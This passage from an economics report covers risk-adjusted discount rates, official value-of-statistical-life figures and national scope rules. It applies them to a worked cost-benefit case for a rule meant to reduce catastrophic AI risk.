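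Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects mainly because these projects combine many complications, including possible effects on growth. An analyst would forecast how many people are alive and how much they consume in each scenario, with and without the policy. The analyst would then convert consumption into wellbeing, weight each scenario by its probability, and compare the totals. Freeman and Groom expect departments to object that they lack the staff and expertise, and reply that departments already put huge effort into estimating the costs and benefits of their largest projects.

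The discount rate in the Ramsey rule depends only on how much wellbeing changes when consumption changes. For a policy that affects human survival, someone must also decide how good it is to be alive at a given level of consumption, because the loss from extinction can't be counted without that judgment. Growth forecasts cannot settle it.

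## Adjusting the discount rate for risk in France, the Netherlands and the UK

The Ramsey rule gives less weight to later benefits partly because people will probably be richer by then. For the same reason, if two projects have the same expected benefit in 2056, but one provides it mainly if the economy is booming and the other mainly if it is in a slump, the second is worth more today. French and Dutch officials adjust their discount rates for this difference. The reviewers of the UK rate recommend that the Treasury do so only in exceptional cases.

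### Why a benefit in bad times is worth more

Suppose consumption per person in some future year is equally likely to be £20,000 or £40,000. One project pays £100 only if consumption is £40,000, and another pays £100 only if it is £20,000. Each has an expected benefit of £50. But with an elasticity μ of 1.25, an extra pound does 2.4 times as much good for someone consuming £20,000 as for someone consuming £40,000, so the second project is worth 2.4 times as much as the first.

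Economists summarise this link with beta, written β. If a 1 percent rise in total consumption goes with a 1 percent rise in a project's benefits, its beta is 1. A beta of zero means the benefits have no link with the economy, and a negative beta means they are largest when the economy does badly. The discount rate is then

rate = risk-free rate + β × price of risk

The price of risk is the extra yearly return that society requires from a project with a beta of 1. A project with a negative beta has a discount rate below the risk-free rate because it works like insurance.

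The formula comes from the same comparison of wellbeing as the Ramsey rule. When both the benefit b and future consumption c_t are uncertain, the most worth paying today is

p = e^(−δt) × E[b × U′(c_t)] / U′(c₀)

where E is the average over possible futures. Each version of the benefit counts according to how much an extra pound would help people in that version of the future. If consumption growth varies randomly from year to year around an average g, with a standard deviation of σ, and follows a bell curve, the rate for discounting the expected benefit works out at

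r = (δ + μg − ½μ²σ²) + β × μσ²

The term in brackets is the risk-free rate. It is a little lower than in the basic Ramsey rule because uncertainty about the future gives people a reason to save. The price of risk is μσ².

With μ at 1.25 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the price of risk is only 0.05 percentage points. A price of risk of 2 points would require a standard deviation of about 13 points, far more than consumption varies in a rich country in normal times. Governments that use a substantial risk premium therefore base it on something else, such as the possibility of rare disasters or the returns that investors require on shares.

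Freeman and Groom describe the market version of the calculation for Britain. Investors in shares currently earn about 5 percentage points more than the risk-free rate. A government can accept less for bearing the same risk because it faces fewer frictions, such as taxes, than the average investor. They put the beta of the average public project at 0.4 to 0.5 and arrive at a premium of 1.9 points. With a beta of 0.45, that premium implies a price of risk of about 4.2 points, compared with the 2.5 points OMB used in 2023 with nearly the same beta.

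### The Arrow-Lind theorem

Governments once relied on the Arrow-Lind theorem of 1970 to justify leaving risk out of the discount rate. Under the theorem, if a project's returns are independent of national income and the government spreads them over enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk shrinks towards zero.

A project might have equal chances of turning out £1 billion better or £1 billion worse than expected. Spread over 45 million adults, that is £22 each. A person who consumes £25,000 a year would pay about a penny to avoid a £22 gamble. Together, the adults would pay roughly £0.6 million to avoid the risk, which is tiny compared with £1 billion. With twice as many adults, the total would halve, because the amount each person would pay depends on the square of their stake.

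The result changes if the project does well only when the economy does. Suppose consumption is 4 percent higher than expected when the project gains £1 billion and 4 percent lower when it loses £1 billion. People then lose their £22 when they need it most. The cost is about £1.10 each, or £50 million in total. With twice as many taxpayers, each would bear half as much, and the total would be the same.

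Freeman and Groom conclude that recent evidence makes the Arrow-Lind theorem hard to support as a guide to public projects, because the benefits of such projects tend to rise and fall with the economy. They warn that analysts who ignore this will overstate the value of projects that deliver most of their benefits in good times. The theorem is mathematically sound, but it assumes that a project's benefits are independent of national income, which is untrue of most roads, railways and power stations. The assumption could hold for some safety measures, and for those the right risk premium is zero, as Arrow and Lind said.

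### The French formula and the Dutch classes

French official guidance applies the formula directly, adding the project's beta times a price of risk of 2.0 percent to a risk-free rate of 1.2 percent. A project with a beta of 1 has a discount rate of 3.2 percent, and one with a beta of 0.5 has a rate of 2.2 percent.

The Dutch working group that reported in 2025 chose three rates instead of a continuous scale. The central rate is 2.8 percent, with 2.2 percent for effects that depend relatively little on the state of the economy and 4.2 percent for those that depend on it heavily. All three rates fall after 35 years. The gap between the low and high rates is 2 percentage points, the same amount by which the French rate rises for each unit of beta. But the lowest Dutch rate is still a percentage point above the French risk-free rate, so the Dutch rules cannot greatly reduce the rate for projects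 that work as insurance.

The table shows the 30-year version of the worked case under these discounting rules and under the UK proposal. The undiscounted benefit is $13 billion in every row, and the rule costs $5 billion.

| Official rule | Discount rate | Present value of the benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, beta 0 | 1.2 percent | $9.1 billion | passes |
| UK proposal, social insurance | 1.5 percent | $8.3 billion | passes |
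| Netherlands, low | 2.2 percent | $6.8 billion | passes |
| Netherlands, central | 2.8 percent | $5.7 billion | passes |
| UK proposal, standard | 3.0 percent | $5.4 billion | passes |
| France, beta 1 | 3.2 percent | $5.1 billion | passes narrowly |
| Netherlands, high | 4.2 percent | $3.8 billion | fails |

In France the rule would fail with a beta above about 1.02. Nobody can estimate the beta of an AI safety rule that precisely, so an analyst who starts from a beta near 1 can't say whether the rule passes. In the Netherlands the result depends on whether the analyst puts the rule in the central or the high class. If French officials kept their risk-free rate but adopted the price of risk implied by British market data, 4.2 points, the benefit with a beta of 1 would fall from $5.1 billion to $2.7 billion.

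A formula in official guidance has little effect if ministries keep using a single familiar rate. Freeman and Groom understand that where governments have published schedules of betas, uptake has been "patchy at best", even in departments that would benefit from a lower rate. Their summary names no countries, so this is only indirect evidence about France and the Netherlands. Still, some departments pass up a rate that would favour their own projects, which suggests that the difficulty of estimating a beta is at least as big an obstacle as any attempt to game the rules.

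### The UK proposal for social insurance

Freeman and Groom accept that the risk premium should in theory vary by project, and say that many of their academic experts argued strongly for this. They still recommend against varying it in most British appraisals. The UK lacks good evidence on the betas of public projects, and financial markets reward beta less reliably than theory predicts. For a small project, they think the gain in accuracy would be too small to justify the work.

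Departments could use a rate other than the standard 3 percent only with the Treasury's consent and on one of two grounds. They could show that a project-specific risk premium was practical, proportionate and based on evidence, or that the project was social insurance, meaning it protects society from severe shocks and brings its largest benefits during a deep economic decline. The reviewers' examples of social insurance are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures against the largest attacks. Such projects would have a risk premium of −0.5 percent, so their rate would start at 1.5 percent, fall to 1.0 percent after 30 years and to 0.75 percent after 75.

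If an average project with a beta of 0.45 has a premium of 1 point, then a premium of −0.5 points corresponds to a beta of about −0.2. That is a mild adjustment for a programme that might have almost no value in most years and enormous value in one, but it has a large effect over long periods. In the 100-year version of the worked case, the benefit is $1.0 billion on the standard schedule and $4.4 billion on the social insurance schedule. With the higher figure, the rule would nearly cover its cost, and it would pass if it cut the chance of the disaster by 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.1.

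The proposal leaves a gap between the two rates. The reviewers' figures imply a rate of 2 percent for a measure whose benefits have no link with the economy, which gives $7.2 billion in the 30-year case. To use that rate, a department would need an exemption on the first ground, which requires evidence that the reviewers say is scarce. The reviewers also want the Treasury to stop asking for results at alternative discount rates. An analyst who couldn't tell whether an AI rule was social insurance would then have to pick one rate and present a single figure, even though uncertainty about the rate might be the most important thing for a minister to know.

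People may also read the category more broadly than the reviewers intended. In IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a group from the UK's professional body for actuaries welcomed the idea and gave flood defences, climate adaptation and resilient infrastructure as examples. These all protect people when something goes wrong, but a local flood barely affects national consumption, so the barrier that prevents it has a beta near zero. That justifies dropping the premium but not making it negative. The reviewers' definition requires a measure to pay off when the country as a whole is poor, so preventing a disaster isn't enough to qualify.

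The Treasury adopted the 3 percent headline rate, but it may not have adopted the 1.5 percent social insurance rate, which was a separate recommendation. The University of York reported that ministers did not accept every recommendation in full. Before using the 1.5 percent rate, a department would need to check that it appears in the Green Book as revised in October 2026.

### The case for a negative beta in AI safety

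If an AI disaster brought down power grids and financial systems, most people would survive but be much poorer. A measure that prepares for such a collapse therefore has a negative beta and resembles the pandemic programmes in the UK review.

The case is stronger for preparation than for prevention. If consumption has halved, each extra pound's worth of emergency supplies does 2.4 times as much good as it would have done without the disaster. Preventing the collapse restores the whole missing half of consumption. The first pounds restored are worth 2.4 times the normal amount, but the last are worth about the normal amount because people are no longer poor, so the average is 1.5 times. Prevention may still be the better policy, since it avoids the entire loss, but an analyst shouldn't value all of that loss at 2.4 times the normal amount.

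That reason for a negative beta doesn't apply to the disaster in the worked case, which might hardly change consumption per survivor. The sign of beta would then depend on how the economy was performing before the disaster.

### The case for a positive beta

AI may be most dangerous in the futures where it is most capable, and those may also be the futures where it has made people rich. If AI progress stalls, there is neither an economic boom nor much of a threat. If danger and wealth do rise together in this way, a safety measure would bring most of its benefits when people are rich, so its beta would be positive.

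Suppose that in 30 years consumption per person is equally likely to be the same as today or, because of AI, four times as high. A measure prevents an average of $5 billion in damage to buildings and equipment. The calculation below uses a μ of 1.25 and a δ of 0.5 percent.

| When the measure prevents damage | Present value | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the economy has stagnated | $4.3 billion | 0.5 percent |
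| Equally in both futures | $2.5 billion | 2.3 percent |
| Only in the AI boom | $0.8 billion | 6.5 percent |

The expected benefit is the same in each row, but the present value varies by a factor of more than five. No official rate in France, the Netherlands or the UK covers that range.

Both arguments can apply, since a disaster could end a boom. If AI first makes people four times richer and a disaster then halves their consumption, the survivors still consume twice as much as people do today. In this example, an extra pound is worth more to the survivors than it is on average across the two futures only if the disaster destroys more than about 60 percent of consumption, and a smaller disaster leaves beta positive.

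Climate economists face the same problem. Freeman and Groom point out that climate economists have long used the insurance argument to justify cutting emissions. If the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, damage will be severe, people will be poorer, and earlier cuts will be worth a great deal. The opposing argument is that an economy that grows quickly for unrelated reasons produces more emissions and has more property exposed to damage, so cuts do the most good when people are rich. The risk adjustment lowers the discount rate if the climate's response is more uncertain than growth, and raises it if growth is more uncertain.

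For AI, there is much less evidence on both, and the link between wealth and danger is more direct because the same technology could create the wealth and the danger. This link favours a positive beta for measures against the misbehaviour of very capable systems. The argument is weaker for measures against people misusing existing AI, which could happen without a boom. A single beta for "AI safety" would hide this difference.

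A positive beta also weakens the case for safety less than the higher discount rate alone suggests. If benefits rise with the economy, the analyst must raise the forecast benefit as well as the discount rate. If the benefit in the worked case grows in line with consumption at 1.5 percent a year, it reaches $20.3 billion after 30 years. At the French rate for a beta of 1, that is worth $7.9 billion today. The $5.1 billion in the earlier table reflects the higher discount rate but none of the growth. If consumption grew by more than about 2 percent a year, a benefit that grew with it and had a beta of 1 would be worth more than a constant benefit with a beta of zero.

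### Beta when the benefit is a life

The argument about sign matters most for property and income. It may matter very little for deaths, because people's willingness to pay for safety rises and falls with their consumption.

If a year of life brings the same wellbeing at any income, the collapse that halves consumption lowers the money value of preventing a death from $13 million to about $5.5 million. But each dollar is then worth 2.4 times as much in wellbeing, so the two effects cancel. They also cancel in a boom, which leaves δ alone as the effective discount rate, whatever the sign of beta.

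Analysts who hold the value per death at $13 million will therefore overvalue lives saved in a collapse if they use an insurance rate, and undervalue lives saved in a boom if they add a risk premium. OMB in effect assumed a beta near zero for life-saving benefits when it argued in 2023 that they depend little on the state of the economy. That assumption is reasonable for small fluctuations, but not if people become several times richer.

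### Which inputs are ethical

Beta is a factual matter, though a difficult one. Two people who agree on how likely each future is, how rich people would be in it and what the measure would achieve there will calculate the same beta. Disagreement about the beta of AI safety measures therefore comes from differing forecasts, many of which can't be checked before the decision has to be made.

The price of risk depends on how much consumption varies, which is a matter of fact, and on μ, which is partly an ethical choice. The standard formula uses the same μ for inequality between rich and poor people today, inequality between generations, and the difference between good and bad luck in the future. But someone could reasonably care a great deal about poverty today and still accept a gamble about 2056. A government still makes an ethical choice if it takes the price of risk from share prices instead,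 or the risk-free rate from bond yields.

The uniform rate of −0.5 percent for social insurance projects is an administrative compromise, not a measurement or a moral principle. It keeps departments from arguing over each project's beta, and it treats a vaccine stockpile and a defence against a much rarer catastrophe as equally good insurance.

### Extinction and the limits of beta

The formula cannot be applied to a disaster that kills everyone. Beta measures how a project's benefits move with consumption, and after extinction there is no consumption and nobody to value an extra pound.

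An analyst might try to treat extinction as extreme poverty. With μ at 1.25, a pound counts for about 5,600 times as much at a thousandth of today's consumption as it does at today's level, and about 32 million times as much at a millionth. This weight grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the present value would depend almost entirely on the tiny consumption figure the analyst chose for a world with no people.

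Leaving extinction out of the calculation doesn't work either. The analyst would then estimate beta only from futures in which people survive and would miss the main benefit of a measure that makes those futures more likely. Such a measure replaces a future in which humanity has died out with one in which people are alive, and its value is the value of their lives, not of money delivered to anyone after extinction.

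Correlation with wealth still matters in that comparison, but its effect is different from its effect in the formula. A positive beta lowers the value of an ordinary benefit because an extra pound is worth less in a rich future. A whole life, however, is at least as good in a rich future as in a poor one. If the risk of extinction is greatest in futures where AI has made people rich, more wellbeing is at stake for any given probability and number of people. Adding a risk premium would then lower the value of preventing extinction when the correlation should raise it.

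## The studies behind official values of a statistical life

The worked case has so far used a value of $13 million for each expected death avoided. The rule avoids 1,000 expected deaths for $5 billion, so even without discounting it passes only if that value is above $5 million. American official values are well above $5 million, but the British one is below it. The difference depends largely on which studies officials chose and when.

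### The official figures

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current VSL at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. The department updates the number every year for inflation and real incomes, but its method dates from 2013. That year, Trottenberg and Rivkin announced a value of $9.1 million, based on a new literature review, in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*. They relied on wage studies that used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a count of American workplace deaths that began in 1992.

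The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same value. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million, also in 2025 prices. These figures come from a 2016 review by Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt, who set quality criteria for studies of fatal illness and fatal injury. The studies that met the criteria gave values between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 prices, and the HHS central value is based on the midpoint of that range. Because both departments rely on much the same American wage research, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

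The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses older evidence. Its value is the average of 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, of which 21 come from labour markets and five from surveys. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 prices, compared with a transport figure of $12.5 million for that year. EPA's science advisers approved the approach for its 2000 guidelines, but the agency now acknowledges that the studies are old and may not reflect current attitudes to risk.

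Britain's Department for Transport valued a "prevented fatality" at £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 cc1242-3W* (2002). The London Economic later reported about £1.8 million. The value combines what people would pay for safety with the output that society loses when someone dies. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* dates the willingness-to-pay method to 1997 and the lost-output method to 1993. The current values are in the department's *TAG data book* (2018). The changes the department announced in November 2026 include a new discount rate but no new casualty survey.

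The most recent international figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in 2025, collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. The OECD based its recommendations on about 2,400 estimates from 2009 to 2023 because it expected newer research to be better. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $7.1 million for OECD members together, all in 2022 prices. According to the OECD, European Commission analyses have relied on older American and European wage studies and surveys, which the EU research project ExternE reviewed in 2005.

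### From a pay premium to a value per death

A wage-risk study starts from the idea that employers must pay more to fill a dangerous job. Economists take records of many thousands of workers, match each worker to the death rate in that kind of job, and fit an equation such as

ln(w) = a + b × p + c × X + e

Here w is yearly pay, and p is the number of deaths a year per 100,000 workers. X stands for other things that affect pay, such as schooling, experience, union membership and the risk of non-fatal injury, and e is what the equation doesn't explain. The important number is b, the proportional increase in pay associated with one more death per 100,000 workers a year.

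Suppose b turns out to be 0.002 and average pay is $60,000. One more death per 100,000 then goes with an extra 0.2 percent of pay, or $120 a year. A group of 100,000 workers would receive $12 million between them and expect one additional death, so the VSL is

0.002 × $60,000 × 100,000 = $12 million

If the standard error of b is 0.0005, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about $6 million to $18 million.

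Small errors in the pay premium make a large difference to the VSL. Dangerous jobs are often also noisy, dirty or far from home, and X may not capture all of that. If $50 of the $120 compensates workers for these conditions rather than for risk, the VSL falls to $7 million, even though $50 is less than 0.1% of the worker's pay.

Errors in the risk data usually bias VSL estimates downward. An industry's average death rate is a poor measure of the danger to an accountant at a mining company, and random mismatches of this kind make the measured wage premium for risk smaller than the true one. When Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi repeated a wage analysis in 1988 with a newer count of workplace deaths, the estimated VSL roughly doubled. EPA warns that most of the wage estimates in its pool may contain considerable measurement error.

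Even a perfect regression would cover only people with jobs. Those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than average, or may have no better offer.

### What surveys measure

Surveys can cover everyone, including parents and the retired, and any kind of risk. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and people find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Someone who offers £30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death may offer only £40 to remove a risk three times as large. The first answer implies a VSL of £3 million and the second £1.3 million.

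The study behind the British figure tried to avoid this by not asking directly about tiny risks of death. It asked people how much they would pay to avoid a particular road injury. It then described a treatment that would cure the injury if it worked and kill the patient if it failed, and asked what chance of failure they would accept. Dividing the first answer by the second gave a VSL. If someone would pay £10,000 to avoid the injury and accept a 1 percent chance of death for the cure, the VSL is about £1 million. If she would accept only 0.5 percent, it is about £2 million, so the method still depends on how well people distinguish between small probabilities.

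The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the British value invalid and proposed £8.59 million instead, nearly five times the official figure. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $11 million, close to EPA's value.

### How the choice of studies changes the value

EPA's list of 26 estimates runs from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The 21 labour-market estimates average $11.7 million and the five survey estimates $6.2 million, so an agency that used only the surveys would cut its VSL by 40 percent. Three of the estimates come from a 1991 study by Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth, which found $1.3 million for American workers, $7.4 million for Australians and $17.0 million for Japanese. A difference in how much people want to stay alive cannot plausibly explain the thirteenfold gap between the American and Japanese estimates.

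The US government has traditionally relied on wage studies and European governments on surveys, but this difference doesn't seem to explain why the American official value is so much higher than the British one. In the OECD's larger and newer collection, the choice between the two methods makes no significant difference, and the recommended value for the EU is almost the same as for the United States, although Americans are considerably richer. Income can't explain most of the gap either. At $1.30 to the pound, the British value of £1.8 million is $2.3 million, a sixth of the American transport value, but American output per person is less than twice Britain's. The age and particular design of the British survey are more likely explanations.

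The value of a statistical life often rises when governments and researchers re-examine the evidence. The OECD describes a 2023 Canadian meta-analysis with a result 60 percent above Canada's official figure, and an Australian review with a result 63 percent above Australia's. New Zealand's transport agency raised its value from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single year. The OECD's recommended value for its members is about 50 percent higher than its 2012 recommendation, after adjusting for inflation and growth, and is based on an entirely different set of studies. The United States is an exception. In 2022 prices, EPA's value is about 25 percent above what the OECD now recommends for Americans, and the transport value is almost 50 percent above it.

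All these reviews depend on what researchers publish. A wage regression can produce a negative VSL, which would mean that workers accept lower wages for more dangerous jobs. A researcher who gets that result will probably assume a mistake and try another specification, but one who gets an implausibly high result may publish it. If the five estimates below $3 million in EPA's pool had not been published, the average would be $12.7 million instead of $10.7 million.

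Economists look for unpublished results by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly above and below the true value. If they are mostly high, the low ones have probably gone unpublished, and economists can estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. In 2012 Hristos Doucouliagos, Tom Stanley and Margaret Giles applied this kind of correction to wage studies and cut the average VSL by 70 to 80 percent. A cut of that size would bring even the $14.2 million transport value below $5 million, and the rule in the worked case would fail the cost-benefit test before any discounting.

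Viscusi answered in 2015 that much of the problem lay in old risk data. When he used studies based on the newer census of workplace deaths, his corrected estimates were higher, and their confidence intervals included the values American agencies use. His argument supports the transport and health departments' values better than EPA's, which is based on studies that all predate that census. The correction can also go too far, because a population that really values safety highly will produce estimates that are both larger and less precise. Still, an agency that makes no allowance for unpublished results probably reports a VSL that is somewhat too high.

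### The worked case with each value

In the table, each value stays in its own price year, and the British figure converts at $1.30 to the pound.

| Value per death | Benefit before discounting | Benefit at 3 percent, disaster in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK, about £1.8 million | $2.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| HHS low, $6.6 million | $6.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| OECD for the United States, $8.5 million | $8.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
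| EPA, $10.7 million | $10.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| HHS central, $14.1 million | $14.1 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Department of Transportation, $14.2 million | $14.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| HHS high, $21.5 million | $21.5 billion | $8.9 billion |

Without discounting, the $5 billion rule passes at every value except the British one, which would have to more than double for the rule to pass. In the 30-year version, discounted at 3 percent, the rule passes with the Department of Transportation's value but fails with EPA's, even if EPA's is raised to about $11.8 million to allow for inflation since 2022.

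The highest HHS value is 3.3 times the lowest. Choosing a 3 percent discount rate instead of 7 percent makes about as much difference to the value of preventing a disaster thirty years away. The choice of VSL therefore matters more for disasters within the next three decades or so, and the choice of discount rate matters more for later ones. If the British value is included, the highest figure is about nine times the lowest, and the discount rate matters more only for disasters at least nearly sixty years away.

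### Where the scaling breaks down

At $13 million per expected death, a resident in the worked case would pay about $38 to remove a 1 in 340,000 chance of death. At the same rate, she would pay $1.3 million to remove a 1 in 10 chance and $13 million to escape certain death, more than most people earn in their lives.

Her actual limit depends on her wealth. Suppose she has lifetime resources of W, faces a probability p of dying, and has no use for money after death. She would pay up to the amount x at which

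U(W − x) = (1 − p) × U(W)

where U is her wellbeing. The next table sets W at $3 million and the elasticity μ at 1.25, and chooses the level of U so that very small risks are worth exactly $13 million per expected death.

| Chance of death removed | Payment implied by the VSL | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 340,000 | $38 | $38 |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $127,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
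| 1 in 2 | $6.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Certain death | $13 million | $2.8 million |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is an accurate guide to what people would pay to avoid a risk of death of up to about 1 percent, but it badly overstates what they would pay to avoid larger risks. It also understates the payment they would require to accept those larger risks, since hardly anyone would agree to certain death for any sum.

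Whether the VSL applies depends on how much a measure changes each person's risk, not on how many people a disaster would kill. It applies to a measure that removes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which would be worth about $13 to each American, counting only her own life, and $4.4 billion to all 340 million of them. It does not apply to a measure that cuts the chance of extinction from 50 percent to zero. Multiplying $13 million by the whole population gives $4.4 quadrillion, roughly 150 times the country's yearly output and more than any group of people could pay.

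The number of deaths also matters because the workers in wage studies face death separately from one another. If one of them dies, her family and friends live on, her savings go to someone, and her town still has doctors and schools. The extra pay she demands reflects this. An AI disaster that killed a million people at once might also destroy much of what the survivors live for, and extinction would leave no one to inherit or remember anything. Analysts who apply the VSL count a 0.1 percent chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 separate road deaths, but wage data don't show whether people consider the two equally bad.

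EPA lists whether a risk is ordinary or catastrophic among eight features that affect how people perceive danger. But its science advisers concluded that research supported adjusting the value of a statistical life only for the timing of a risk and for rising incomes over time. Official values therefore contain no premium for catastrophe, which reflects a lack of evidence rather than a finding that the right premium is zero.

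### Which selection rules are ethical

Rejecting a study for poor accident data and correcting for unpublished results are scientific decisions that improve estimates of what people will pay for safety. Choosing whose willingness to pay should count is not a scientific decision.

Richer people pay more for safety. EPA's advisers support raising the VSL as the country grows richer, but not setting different values for rich and poor Americans. The evidence for both adjustments is similar, so the difference is ethical. A government that valued poor citizens' lives less than rich citizens' lives would violate most people's idea of equal treatment. Between countries, however, the OECD recommends by default that each country's VSL be proportional to its income, though it accepts a single value for a group such as the EU.

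The choice of average is partly ethical, because a mean gives more weight to people with more money to spend. The OECD also offers a value for the household in the middle of the income distribution, which for the United States is 80 percent of the mean, or about $6.8 million.

Whether to adjust the VSL for age is more contentious. HHS divides its VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, discounted at 3 percent, and gets $611,000 per year of life. At that rate, with the same discounting, preventing a death is worth about $5 million if the person has ten years left and about $18 million if they have seventy. HHS uses these figures for effects that it measures in years of life. But willingness to pay doesn't fall steadily with age. EPA reports that some wage studies find that it peaks in middle age, others find no clear pattern, and a few find that it rises. EPA recommends against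 both adjusting by life-years and using a separate value for each age group.

In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance on 24 February, citing weak supporting evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits. Better studies of how much parents will pay to protect a child couldn't settle whether a government should value a ten-year-old's life above her grandmother's. Valuing lives differently by age would matter little for a disaster that struck residents at random, but an engineered virus that mainly killed the old would look far less serious to an analyst who counted life-years than to one who counted every life equally.

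A premium for dread also involves both a factual question and a value judgment. The factual question is whether people will pay more to avoid a frightening death. The OECD found a significant difference only for cancer, which it considered too varied a disease to support a standard adjustment. If people did dread death by AI more than death on the road, officials would still have to decide whether that justified spending more public money to prevent it. An official might say yes because dread is itself a harm, or no because a death on the road is just as great a loss.

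### EPA's 2026 decision to leave deaths out of the total

An agency can also keep its VSL but stop using it, as EPA did in January 2026 for fine particles and ozone, the two air pollutants behind most of the monetized benefits of American clean-air rules. EPA first did this in a final rule that loosened emission limits for gas turbines at power plants. Its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gave a dollar value for the industry's costs but not for health effects. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported, citing an internal email, that the same language would appear in all proposals from EPA's air office.

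An EPA spokeswoman disputed the headlines, telling Bloomberg that not monetizing the effects "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" them (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). EPA said the change would last only until it has enough confidence in its modelling. Its guidelines still recommend valuing a life at $10.7 million, so reports that it now values a life at zero misdescribe them. But EPA has promised only to keep counting emissions. The analysis therefore gives costs in dollars and pollution in tons, without connecting the tons to deaths.

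EPA argued that its past estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed its methods. They also note that costs are uncertain. EPA gave cost uncertainty six lines in the turbine analysis, admitted that its cost figures might be too high, and published them anyway. This is the strongest objection to the policy, because doubt about an estimate is a reason to show a wide range, and omitting uncertain benefits while keeping uncertain costs biases the comparison.

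In 2024 EPA expected its stricter standard for fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. It estimated the health benefits of tighter turbine limits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

The legal effect is narrower than the public reaction suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that presidential orders require the comparison of costs with monetary benefits, while the Clean Air Act mostly tells EPA to set limits on other grounds. Outside economists can still do the calculation. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the air-pollution harm from repealing federal standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

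Researchers have studied the link between fine particles and death for decades, in large populations and with actual deaths to count, yet EPA still judged the evidence too uncertain to support a dollar figure. Nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. If an agency applied EPA's standard to the worked case, it would report a cost of $5 billion and no dollar figure for the benefits, whatever VSL its guidelines contained.

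## Who is counted: residents, foreigners, poorer people and people not yet born

An analyst needs to know whose deaths to count before applying a VSL. The question doesn't arise in the worked case, because all 1 million victims live in the country whose government is considering the rule. But an AI disaster that ended humanity would kill about 8.2 billion people. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage point would avoid 8.2 million expected deaths, about 340,000 of them (4 percent) among US residents.

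### Three scope rules

In the 2003 circular, back in force since 2025, OMB tells agencies to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents" of the United States and to report effects beyond its borders separately. OMB (2023), explaining its revision, called this wording potentially unclear, because some Americans live abroad and events abroad can affect Americans at home.

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) kept citizens and residents as the usual focus of the main analysis, but added that in some contexts "it may be particularly appropriate to include effects experienced by noncitizens residing abroad". For example, effects on foreigners might stand in for effects on Americans that are hard to measure, or for national interests such as security. Counting global harm might also encourage other countries to regulate the same problem, or a legal obligation might require or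 support a global calculation. The case for encouraging other countries to regulate would have applied well to a frontier AI rule, since a dangerous system built in one country can harm people everywhere.

An agency that led with a global figure would generally have had to publish a domestic one too, unless it couldn't separate the two with reasonable accuracy. OMB decided in 2021 that such a separation was impossible for greenhouse gases. For human extinction it is easy, because the American share of the deaths equals the American share of the population. Losses from a disaster that began abroad and left survivors would be harder to split, because the American part would depend on trade, finance and how far the disaster spread.

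HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines the social value of a proposal as "the value it brings to residents of the United Kingdom". Read literally, this includes a French nurse in Leeds but excludes a British pensioner in Spain. The American rules, by contrast, count citizens wherever they live. The Treasury also refers to the whole population that the UK government serves, which might include the pensioner. Either way, because the UK has only about 69 million residents, a British appraisal would leave out more than 99 percent of the deaths in a human extinction.

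### When national scope changes the verdict

If preventing one death is valued at $13 million, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth $4.4 trillion to US residents alone. Even if the disaster is a hundred years away and the analyst discounts at 7 percent, the benefit is $5.1 billion, just above the $5 billion cost of the rule in the worked case. A rule that reduces risk this much can therefore pass a cost-benefit test even when the analyst counts only US residents.

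Whether a government counts people abroad can decide the result when a rule reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose a rule costing about $5 billion cut the risk of imminent human extinction by one in a million. It would avoid 340 expected deaths in the United States and 8,200 worldwide. The American benefit would be $4.4 billion, so the rule would fail if only Americans were counted. If people abroad have on average a fifth of American incomes, and the analyst scales the value of a statistical life (VSL) in proportion, the worldwide benefit would be about $25 billion. If every government counted only its own residents, each could reject the rule, even though the worldwide benefit would be five times the cost.

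### The case for and against counting foreigners

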